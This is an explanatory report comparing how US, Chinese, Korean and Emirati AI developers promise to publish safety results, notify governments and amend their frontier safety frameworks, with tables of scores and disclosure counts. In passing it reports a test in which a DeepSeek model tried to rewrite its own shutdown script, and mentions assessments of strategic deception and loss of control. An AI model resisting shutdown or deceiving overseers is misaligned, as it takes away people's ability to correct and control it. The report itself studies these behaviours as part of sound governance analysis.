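# Disclosure, government reporting and amendment rules in US and non-Western frontier AI safety frameworks

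## What is a frontier safety framework, and who has published one?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and manage severe risks from its most capable models. Severe risks are those that could lead to many deaths or to damage on a national scale. For example, a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, automate attacks on critical infrastructure, or escape its developer's control. Companies give these documents different names, such as Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework, and Risk Management Framework, but this report calls them all "frameworks".

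Most of a framework covers the developer's internal practices, but a few sentences concern people outside the company. In a publication clause, the developer promises to make safety information public. In a notification clause, it promises to inform a government body of a dangerous capability or an incident. An amendment clause sets out how the developer may change the framework, who approves the change and how the public learns of it. Without clauses like these, outsiders have little way of knowing whether the developer followed the rest of the framework.

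Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. For example, under the Anthropic policy in force in late 2025, a model crosses the first weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. The developer tests a model during training and before release, and compares the results with the threshold. If the model has crossed it, the developer tightens security to prevent theft of the model and restricts what users can get out of it. If adequate safeguards are not ready, the developer delays the release and, under some frameworks, also stops training.

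Not every framework has all these parts. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a document that a developer publishes with a particular model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. To check whether a company followed its rules, a reader needs both the framework, which sets out the general rules, and the system card, which reports the results for one model. A model has open weights if its developer releases its parameters, the numbers that training produced, for anyone to download. Outsiders can then run, test and alter the model without asking the developer, and they can run it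 without the filters that the developer uses on its own website. Because the developer cannot recall the copies, the decision to release weights is close to final.

### From voluntary policies to the Seoul commitments

METR introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic put the first one into practice that September. OpenAI followed in December with a test version of its Preparedness Framework. No law required either company to write one.

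The practice spread in May 2024, when Britain and South Korea held an AI summit in Seoul. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies committed to publishing a framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada; Mistral AI of France; NAVER and Samsung Electronics of South Korea; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates; and Zhipu AI of China, now called Z.ai. Four more companies had joined by the end of 2025.

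The signatories agreed that they "will" provide public transparency on how they carry out the commitments, except where publishing would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company decides for itself whether an exception applies. If it decides against publishing, it "should still share" the more detailed information with trusted actors, including its home government, "as appropriate". The signatories also accepted that their approach might change as the science developed, and promised to explain any such change and their reasons in public updates.

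The promise to the public is worded more firmly than the promise to governments. The commitments define a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. NAVER would therefore most naturally share information with the South Korean government, G42 with the UAE's and Zhipu with China's. None of the three specifically promised to tell the US or UK government anything. The commitments also don't provide for an inspector or penalties.

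The definition of "frontier AI" leaves another gap. The commitments apply only to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company whose best model is a year behind the leaders could reasonably argue that it has no frontier model and so has no duty to share test results. This matters more for the smaller signatories than for Google or OpenAI.

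Some developers must now have a framework by law. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to write one, publish it on their websites and comply with it.

### Who has published a framework

The twelve companies on METR's list as of December 2025 were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, NAVER, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Ten of them were among the original sixteen companies that signed in Seoul. The other six signatories were missing from the list ten months after the deadline: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the sixteen, still had no framework by mid-2026.

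The table adds the Chinese documents that METR did not count.

| Developer | Home | First framework | Later versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | September 2023 | 2.2 by December 2025 |
| OpenAI | United States | December 2023 (test version) | 2 by December 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | United States (laboratory in London) | May 2024 | 3.0 by December 2025 |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI | United States | February 2025 (xAI's as a draft) | |
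| NAVER | South Korea | 2024 (test version) | 2.0 on 7 July 2026 |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | February 2025 | |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory with Concordia AI | China | July 2025 | 2.0 by December 2026 |
| DeepSeek | China | 3 December 2026 | |

The non-Western documents vary in kind. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, wrote the one that most resembles its American counterparts, with help from METR and from SaferAI, a French non-profit. The framework began with two thresholds, for biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, and listed autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as possible additions. It ties these thresholds to four levels of safeguards on use and four levels of security. G42 allows for open-source release at the lowest security level.

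NAVER, which runs South Korea's largest search engine, has moved away from that approach. Its 2024 test version dealt with loss of control and with misuse such as biochemical weapons. NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) assesses services, such as a shopping agent or a search summary, instead of models alone. It sorts risks by whom they affect (users, members of society, the wider "AI service ecosystem") and by what they threaten (life and physical safety, economic value, freedom from unjust discrimination). It has no capability thresholds and does not mention biological weapons, so it may no longer count as a frontier safety framework. It belongs in the comparison because it replaced the document that NAVER published after signing the Seoul commitments, and because NAVER now combines its own models with other companies', which makes a service-level approach sensible for much of what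 it does.

The Shanghai framework comes from a state-backed research laboratory and a Beijing safety consultancy. The laboratory is unusual among the publishers in the table because it uses the framework largely to examine other developers' models, as well as to state its own rules as a developer. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the first version within weeks. Version 1.5, a report under the same title (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), assessed cyber offence, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. AI45Lab, the laboratory's safety group, describes it as an incremental update with tests of more recent models.

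The table excludes TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), despite its confusingly similar name, because it is state guidance for the whole AI sector rather than a set of commitments a developer has made for itself. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, drew it up under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of AI services.

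DeepSeek is the most recent company to publish a framework, and it did so late given the models it builds. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed in January 2025 that DeepSeek had released an open reasoning model that competed with OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek was not among the sixteen companies at Seoul, and nearly two years passed before it published a framework.

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of what it calls an internal framework in the Transparency Center of its website. The summary covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek places a new model in one of three tiers, which the technology reporter 程 (2026) describes in detail in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. An L1 model is weaker than the strongest available open-weight model, and DeepSeek may put it online and release its weights.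 An L2 model equals or beats that open-weight model but is weaker than the leading models in the frontier reference group. DeepSeek must then analyse how near the model comes to certain red lines, apply safeguards, test the open-weight version without its external filters, and get its ethics committee's approval. An L3 model matches or exceeds the frontier group, and DeepSeek withholds its weights unless the analysis shows a margin of safety, which the company records internally. The ethics committee has at least seven members, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). They come from DeepSeek's own teams, and the company may invite outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that the hosted service and the open weights need separate approvals, so DeepSeek could offer a model online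 and never release it for download. 刘 (2026) points out in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the approvals are separate because the filters run on DeepSeek's servers and are not included with the weights.

These tiers compare DeepSeek's model with other companies' models, so the same model can drop from L2 to L1 because a rival has published a stronger one. Anthropic's threshold describes what a person could do with the model, so it stays the same whatever competitors release. One argument for DeepSeek's approach is that a model adds less risk if an equally dangerous one is already free to download. But a careless release by one company would then loosen the conditions on the next. The red lines are presumably there to prevent this, yet DeepSeek requires the red-line analysis only from L2 upwards.

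### How to read a clause

All of these documents contain sentences that sound like promises, but quite a few of those sentences commit the company to very little. Five questions help identify which ones.

1. Whom does the developer tell? The public, a regulator, a safety institute and "trusted actors" are very different audiences.
2. What triggers it? It might be the release of a model, the crossing of a threshold, an incident or a date in the calendar. If there is no trigger, nobody can say that the developer missed it.
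3. What must the developer disclose? "Test results" is a narrower demand than "information about safety", and harder to satisfy with a brochure.
4. By when?
5. Is the verb "will", "aim to" or "may"?

The verbs in a framework deserve closer scrutiny than they usually get, because they show whether a company has committed to act. Amazon writes that once a model has crossed a critical threshold, its development team "will apply appropriate safeguards". This is a commitment, although Amazon decides which safeguards are appropriate. xAI's framework outlines thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", so the company could use none of them without contradicting that statement.

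NAVER's new Korean framework has a clause on disclosure under the heading "Sharing Our Experience and Insights". NAVER writes that through publications such as its AI Safety Progress Report "we regularly share our AI Safety activities and outcomes". The audience is clear enough, since NAVER says in the same chapter that it shares its experience with users and the broader public. No event triggers disclosure, so NAVER could release a new model or find a serious fault in an old one without having to report either. "Activities and outcomes" could mean full test results, or just a list of workshops and a research partnership. "Regularly" sets no interval, so a report every three years would satisfy the clause. The clause is also in the present tense, which makes it a description of what NAVER does. If NAVER stopped sharing, the description would become inaccurate, but it would be hard to point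 to a promise that NAVER had broken.

The clause scores one out of five, which is harsh for a company that may well publish a useful report every year, but the questions measure only what an outsider could hold the company to. If NAVER had promised to publish the safety test results for each new model on its website within thirty days of release, the clause would be barely longer and anyone could check whether the company had complied.

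## What do developers promise to publish about their safety tests?

Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek promise to publish safety findings about particular models. NAVER promises regular reports about its safety work in general, and so does G42 in the summary of its framework on its website. Those reports could include test results, but neither company promises to publish them. DeepSeek's promise is therefore closer to those of the two American developers than to those of the other non-Western developers.

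### Anthropic

Most of Anthropic's promises about publication concern risk reports, in which a developer argues how large the severe risks from its models are. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the rules. It took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December.

Anthropic "will publish" a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model available to the public on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. For each model, Anthropic must give the results of its tests for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, describe the safeguards, and discuss how well they work. It must then estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

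The reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that it could pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports, either because it might act against its developer's intentions or because it could automate research. They automatically cover any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. This promise is unusual. A laboratory may use its strongest model for months before releasing it to customers, and a promise that applies only from release doesn't cover that period.

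In two cases, Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis without waiting six months. When it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it will publish an analysis of the new one. When it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those models, it will publish an analysis within 30 days.

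Smaller improvements can take longer to appear in a Risk Report. Suppose Anthropic published a report on 1 March that covered its models as of 30 January. A slightly better model released on 31 January would miss that report, and the next would be due by 1 September, seven months after the release. A system card would probably cover the model in the meantime, but the policy assumes system cards will be published and sets deadlines only for Risk Reports.

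Anthropic may redact the public version to comply with the law, protect intellectual property, protect privacy, or keep dangerous information from people who would misuse it. It introduces these reasons with "include but are not limited to", so it could also redact for other reasons. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. Anthropic also promises to show the full report to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version were misleading.

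The promise of outside review is weaker. Anthropic "will work toward" regular public reviews of its Risk Reports by independent organisations, but it must commission one only when two conditions hold together:

- The report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Roughly, the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation.
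- The redactions are so heavy that someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

Anthropic's own leadership and oversight bodies decide whether either condition holds. One of those bodies, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can also demand a review in other cases. Anthropic (2026) added that power in version 3.2 in April, along with a requirement that the trust approve the reviewers.

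A reviewer in this process receives a nearly complete report, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer assesses the reasoning and also whether the redactions were reasonable, which readers of the public version can't do. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret. For example, under the terms of METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's text, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

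Anthropic can justify going ahead partly by arguing that the industry's models pose a high risk but that its own add little to it. If it does, it must publish what it knows about how its competitors' models and safeguards compare with its own. It must also report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic's earlier promise was much less specific. In October 2024, the company said it would "publicly release key information" about the evaluation and deployment of its models, leaving out sensitive details. That wording left Anthropic to decide what was key and when to release it.

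### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a post about the 2025 revision, OpenAI promised to "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release". These findings come from tests under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which concentrates on three areas of dangerous capability, one of which is biological and chemical capability.

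That sentence does well on the five questions. The audience is the public, the trigger is a release, the deadline is the same day, and the verb is firm. But two of its terms are vague. "Findings" could mean a full set of scores or a paragraph of conclusions, and OpenAI decides which models count as "frontier". OpenAI narrowed the second term by listing releases for which it had already published findings, including Operator and deep research, which are products built on models, and o3-mini, a small model. It would be awkward for OpenAI to argue later that a similar product or a smaller model fell outside the promise.

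xAI has also committed in its framework to share evaluation results. That comes from Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a study by SaferAI, who mention the commitment because xAI then released its Grok 4 model without a model card.

The same study finds that Google DeepMind's framework relies more than Meta's on discretionary wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Meta commits more explicitly to working out how its models could cause catastrophic harm and to monitoring them after release. It could keep both commitments without publishing what it finds.

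### G42 and NAVER

In the summary of its framework, under "External Collaboration and Transparency", G42 promises "Public disclosure of the Framework and annual transparency reports". The reports are clearly meant for the public and will appear every year, whereas NAVER offers no schedule, but it is unclear what they will contain. G42 could meet this promise by publishing scores from its tests for biological and cyber risks or by describing its committees.

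The line also has no verb, so the fifth question has no answer. I would normally attribute that to web-page style, but the rest of the summary is no firmer about results. G42 says it regularly evaluates its models and documents its design decisions, risk assessments and safety measures, but it doesn't say that anyone outside the company will see those documents. It does plan to share threat intelligence with industry partners, so they may learn more than the public.

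NAVER promises to "regularly share" its activities and outcomes through an AI Safety Progress Report, but sets no trigger or deadline for publishing it. It also promises to test whether each AI service works as intended and whether it produces harmful or inaccurate output. It uses the results to decide whether the service meets its safety standards, and it keeps testing after launch. For services in high-risk areas that could seriously affect people, it also assesses the impact before launch. The report could include the results of this work, but NAVER does not promise to publish them for any named model or service.

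NAVER could publish safety test results for each service rather than each model, since it tests services. Its services combine several models, so users would learn little about a service from one model's results.

NAVER is more forthcoming with its users. It promises to explain how a service uses AI, and to post a clear notice where people could mistake generated content for real content and be harmed. Users may find this more useful than biological-weapons test scores, but it gives researchers almost nothing they could use to check NAVER's safety claims.

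### DeepSeek and the Chinese commitments

DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every release of a general-purpose model, and a technical report where appropriate. The required minimum contents are mostly ordinary product information: the model's version, size, architecture, licence, intended uses and known limitations, and a description of its training data, including how DeepSeek handled personal information.

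The last item is the important one for safety. DeepSeek must confirm that it assessed the model under its policy and state which risk areas the assessment covered. It must also summarize the test results, including those from outside testers, and give its main conclusions and its reasons for the release, so critics have something specific to dispute. OpenAI's one-sentence promise contains no such list.

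However, the word "summary" leaves DeepSeek free to choose which results to publish. ChinaTechNews reports that in an outside test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. People who download the weights need the unfiltered figure, while people who use DeepSeek's website need the filtered one. The policy requires DeepSeek to test models without filters before it releases their weights, but a summary could give either figure or neither.

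DeepSeek also keeps some of its most useful analysis internal. For each kind of harm, staff record how severe and how likely it is, how uncertain the estimate is, how much the new model adds to the risk, and how the risk accumulates, but DeepSeek has not committed to publishing the full analysis. 刘 makes clear that the evidence that an L3 model, the most capable kind, has enough of a safety margin for open release also stays internal. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) calls it "documented evidence", which an English reader could easily mistake for a public document.

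The red lines themselves are easier to find, because DeepSeek refers to categories from the public framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. An outsider can look up the kinds of danger DeepSeek has in mind, but not how close DeepSeek thinks a model has come to them. DeepSeek chooses how much of the framework to adopt, and the framework can't oblige any other company to publish. The laboratory has also tested other developers' models itself and made the results public, as in the February 2026 report by Liu and colleagues.

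DeepSeek can reasonably answer complaints about missing analysis by saying that anyone can download an open model and test it, which is one of the reasons it gives for releasing weights. I find this answer fairly convincing for L1 models, which are weaker than the best open model already available. It fails when DeepSeek withholds the weights of a stronger model and offers it only through its website and API. Outsiders can still send questions to the model, but they can't remove its filters, and DeepSeek keeps private the analysis that led it to withhold the weights.

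DeepSeek had promised transparency before this policy. In December 2024 it was one of 17 Chinese companies that signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). The signatories promised to test their models for severe threats, to be open with governments and the public about what frontier models can and can't do, and to set up teams or structures responsible for safety.

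Singer thinks the Chinese drafters drew directly on the Seoul commitments because the wording is so close. But the Seoul text is mainly about setting red lines and deciding what to do if a model crosses them, while the Chinese text has more on securing data and critical infrastructure and includes a line on safety measures for open-source projects.

No law forced the companies to sign the pledge, but an industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led the work, and a think tank under the same ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, announced it. An earlier pledge from that alliance later contributed to binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company might therefore take a loosely worded pledge more seriously than an American company would. But a general promise to be open about capabilities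 and limitations gives outsiders very little to check. DeepSeek's policy is more useful because it names a document, lists what must be in it, and ties it to each release.

### The clauses side by side

The table applies the five questions to the promises whose terms are specific enough to compare.

| Developer | Who is told? | What triggers it? | What must the developer disclose? | By when? | How firm is the wording? |
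|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Risk Report) | Public, with redactions | The calendar | Test results, safeguards, remaining risk and reasons, for all public models and some internal ones | Every 3–6 months | "will publish" |
| Anthropic (single model) | Public | A significantly more capable public model, or a significantly riskier internal one | Analysis of that model's risks | On release, or within 30 days for an internal model | "will publish" |
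| OpenAI | Public | Release of a frontier model | "Preparedness findings" | With the release | "continue to publish" |
| DeepSeek | Public | Release of a general-purpose model | Summary of test results, conclusions and reasons for release | With the release | Firm for the model card; "where appropriate" for the technical report |
| G42 (web summary) | Public | The calendar | "Transparency reports", contents unspecified | Yearly | No verb |
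| NAVER | Users and the public | Nothing | "Activities and outcomes" | "Regularly" | Present tense: "we regularly share" |

If a company promises to publish only when it releases a model, it has not promised to publish anything about a model it considers too dangerous to release. DeepSeek, for example, will not release a model if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, and without a release there is no model card. The public would then hear nothing about what may be DeepSeek's most important test result. Anthropic's promise about internal models closes part of this gap, but only for certain risks and only once Anthropic has decided that they are significantly greater than before.

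Companies can publish more than they promised. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before. Its promise to publish findings "with each frontier model release" would have allowed it to wait until it released Astra.

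### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

Reading clauses one at a time can make a framework look better or worse than it is. In SaferAI's study, the most detailed attempt to score whole documents, Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and recorded their reasoning and supporting quotations for each score. They took the criteria from earlier work that adapts risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI.

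The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial answer, and so on up to 100%. A company that writes "we may consider" scores lower than one that writes "we will". One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency between companies.

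Transparency is part of the governance dimension, along with decision-making, internal advice and challenge, audits, board oversight, and risk culture, so a governance score is only a rough guide to how much a developer promises to publish. A company could raise its score with good audits and an active board without promising to publish anything.

| Developer | Overall score | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|
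| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NAVER | 10% | 17% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |

The overall scores are low everywhere, partly because SaferAI measured a young industry against much older ones, an aspirational standard it says it chose deliberately. The comparison between companies is more informative. G42 came third overall and second on governance, ahead of OpenAI. NAVER came second to last overall but narrowly beat xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind on governance. NAVER's lead of one or two points over xAI and Meta means little because the scoring depends on judgement. Still, only two of the five US companies in the table, Anthropic and OpenAI, do well on governance, so the scores don't support the idea that US developers as a group promise more than the others.

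G42's result needs a caveat because SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. The authors disclose this and publish their reasons for each score so that readers can check them. Even without favouritism, an organisation with firm views on what a framework should contain will probably help to write one that does well on its own test.

A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion in the study would score 51% overall and 75% for governance, well above any one company's score. A developer could combine publication clauses in the same way, taking OpenAI's deadline, DeepSeek's requirement to give reasons and include outside tests, and Anthropic's rules on internal models and redactions. The result would be considerably stronger than any clause in the first table, and each part is something a competitor has already promised.

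Stelling and colleagues took the promises in each framework at face value, so a careless company with a good document could score higher than a careful one with a thin document. They did not score system cards or other publications, so promises made there didn't count. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, it committed to writing a report on sabotage risks for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, but this fairly specific promise was not in the framework that SaferAI scored.

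Some of the scores are also out of date. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. The rewrite introduced Risk Reports, so the 49% score for governance does not reflect them. The effect on the overall score is harder to guess, because Anthropic also dropped its promise to keep the risks from its own models at an acceptable level regardless of what other developers do.

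NAVER's 10% score is for the framework that version 2.0 replaced in July 2026. Version 2.0 would probably lose points for having no capability thresholds, though it might gain some for making the board of directors the final decision-maker on AI safety. xAI had already replaced its draft with a final version in August 2025 and removed specific capability thresholds. DeepSeek had no framework to score.

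The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* is more recent and covers DeepSeek, but it grades companies on their safety practices more broadly. Anthropic again came first, partly because of its relatively strong transparency. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The three companies that failed were xAI (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (Europe). The institute graded DeepSeek about five months before the company published its policy, so the grade does not reflect the policy's promise of a model card with reasons and test results.

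## What safety results do developers publish in practice?

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published a count showing that Chinese developers rarely release safety results for their models, and that most of the results they do release come out after the model.

### The SemiAnalysis count

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese developers (Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai). The main totals below come from China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), and the number of late results from Antipov's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), an article in the Russian security press.

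| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
| The result was available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| The result came after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The rows don't add up exactly. Six of the 31 results appear in neither timing group, presumably because SemiAnalysis could not date them. Thirteen releases are counted in neither the 31 nor the 813, probably because their developers wrote something about safety without giving results for the exact model released.

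The count includes only specific, public results tied to a particular version of a model. Results could concern harmful answers, ways around the model's restrictions, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. The count excludes statements about a company's commitment to safety. It also excludes tests that a company ran privately or showed only to a regulator, so it measures how much developers publish rather than how much they test.

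The 3.6% figure depends heavily on what counts as a release. The total averages about 95 releases per company in less than six years, so it almost certainly includes many minor updates and small variants. If a company releases one model in eight sizes and publishes a thorough safety report on only the largest, it scores 12.5%, even though it reported on the version most likely to be dangerous.

But correcting for this doesn't improve the developers' record much. If only one release in ten was a major new model, and every published result belonged to one of those, about 86 major models would have 31 results between them, or 36%. Only nine would have had a result at launch, so about 90% would still have been released without one.

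The percentage is also lower because the sample starts in 2021, when no developer had a frontier safety framework. However, SemiAnalysis found almost the same pattern among reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Of these, 93% had no published safety result, although most are recent and they include some of the most capable models in the sample.

The late results came a median of 42 days after launch, and the slowest took 349 days. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can still act on a late finding by adding a filter or withdrawing the model. If it has released the weights, other people have copies that it can't withdraw. New versions also arrive quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and its successor in mid-August, so a result published 42 days after launch would have come after most of GLM-5.2's time as the company's best model.

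Few of the results concern the risks that frameworks are meant to manage. According to Antipov, only four of the nine results available at launch dealt with behavioural safety, meaning how the model acts when people use it. Only three documents covered a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological threats. Readers could almost never have learned from the published results whether a new Chinese model had come near a capability threshold.

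Nobody appears to have counted US releases by the same method, so there is no US figure to compare with the 3.6%. US companies also release small models and frequent updates, and counting all of them would lower their percentages too.

### No published result, or no test?

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer kept its results private or never ran the tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised DeepSeek for releasing its V3.2 model without any apparent safety testing. DeepSeek may have tested the model without publishing the results, but people can reasonably assume the worst when a company discloses nothing. The model cards that DeepSeek has now promised would show whether it tests future models.

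Chinese developers release models quickly, which gives some reason to think that their testing is often brief. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article about Chinese laboratories, estimates that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months. According to the article, Chinese developers use the extra time to keep improving their benchmark scores. It also suggests that SpaceXAI, the American company that now develops xAI's Grok models, is closer to the Chinese pace. These are one commentator's estimates, since the companies don't publish when they finish training. If the estimates are roughly right, a developer that releases within days would have to do much of its safety testing during training to have results ready at launch.

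Developers sometimes release models anonymously, so users don't know whose safety report to look for. In August 2026, Z.ai confirmed that Ox Alpha, an anonymous model already popular on OpenRouter and other platforms, was its own GLM-5.3 Flash. Anonymous releases can also make it hard to say whether a safety result was available "at launch", since the launch could be the day the model appeared or the day the developer claimed it.

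### The grades for information sharing

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers US and Chinese companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies in six areas. The table shows the two areas most relevant to disclosure.

| Company | Home | Information sharing | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | B- | C+ |
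| Google DeepMind | United States (laboratory in London) | B- | C+ |
| Meta | United States | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D | F |
| xAI | United States | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | China | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | D- | F |

Three US companies received much higher grades for information sharing than everyone else. Meta's grade was only one step above those of the highest-graded Chinese companies. xAI received the same grade as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and Mistral received the same grade as DeepSeek. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is much wider than the one between xAI and DeepSeek.

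It would be a mistake to read the information-sharing column as a grade for publishing test results. None of its ten indicators is specifically about results for particular models:

- Two concern technical documents: the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a model receives before a user's message, and the specification of how the model should behave.
- Five concern voluntary commitments. These include the Seoul commitments, the EU's code of practice and whether the company answered the institute's own survey.
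- Two concern risks and incidents, including whether the company notifies governments.
- One concerns how the company engages with proposed safety regulation.

One of the five voluntary commitments is an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Whether a company endorses it is some evidence of the company's opinions, but very little evidence of how much safety information it shares. A developer could publish excellent results for every model and still score badly in this column if it kept its system prompts secret and joined none of the commitments.

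The risk assessment column is more relevant here because it covers tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, and independent review of the developer's evaluations. The panel graded what companies had done rather than what they had promised, relying largely on public material such as model cards. All three Chinese companies and Mistral failed, while xAI narrowly passed with a D-.

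A company that tests thoroughly in private could therefore receive a worse grade than it deserves. The institute's survey let companies correct this by describing unpublished work, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. Z.ai still failed on risk assessment, although the institute considered it more transparent than its Chinese peers. The institute also praised Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour.

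Neither the index nor the SemiAnalysis count includes the Emirati developer G42 or the South Korean developer NAVER, so their findings about Chinese developers are not evidence about either company.

### GLM-5.3 and MiniMax M4

Two Chinese releases after the index's cut-off date came with much more information about dangerous capabilities. The first was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, launched on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, and paying customers could use it through Z.ai's own services.

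Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on two cybersecurity tests, and DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) compares them with other models' scores. CyberGym tests whether a model can find a flaw in source code and confirm it by triggering an error. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, the highest result on the test and slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%. ExploitBench tests whether a model can go on to attack hardened software. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on it, well below GPT-5.6 Sol's 76.5% but more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4%.

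The second jump seems to have surprised Z.ai. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company wrote that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up the final stage of training. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it had not intended the model's ability to exploit them to rise so sharply. The disclosure is useful to other developers, and Z.ai had not promised it in any framework.

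Still, both scores measure what the model can do, not how often it refuses to help a criminal or how easily someone can talk it out of refusing. Developers also have a commercial reason to publish high cyber capability scores, since security companies will pay for a model that finds flaws. Z.ai put the capability in the title of its launch announcement, "GLM-5.3: Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities". Poor refusal results would be much harder to advertise, so whether a company publishes them is a better test of its openness.

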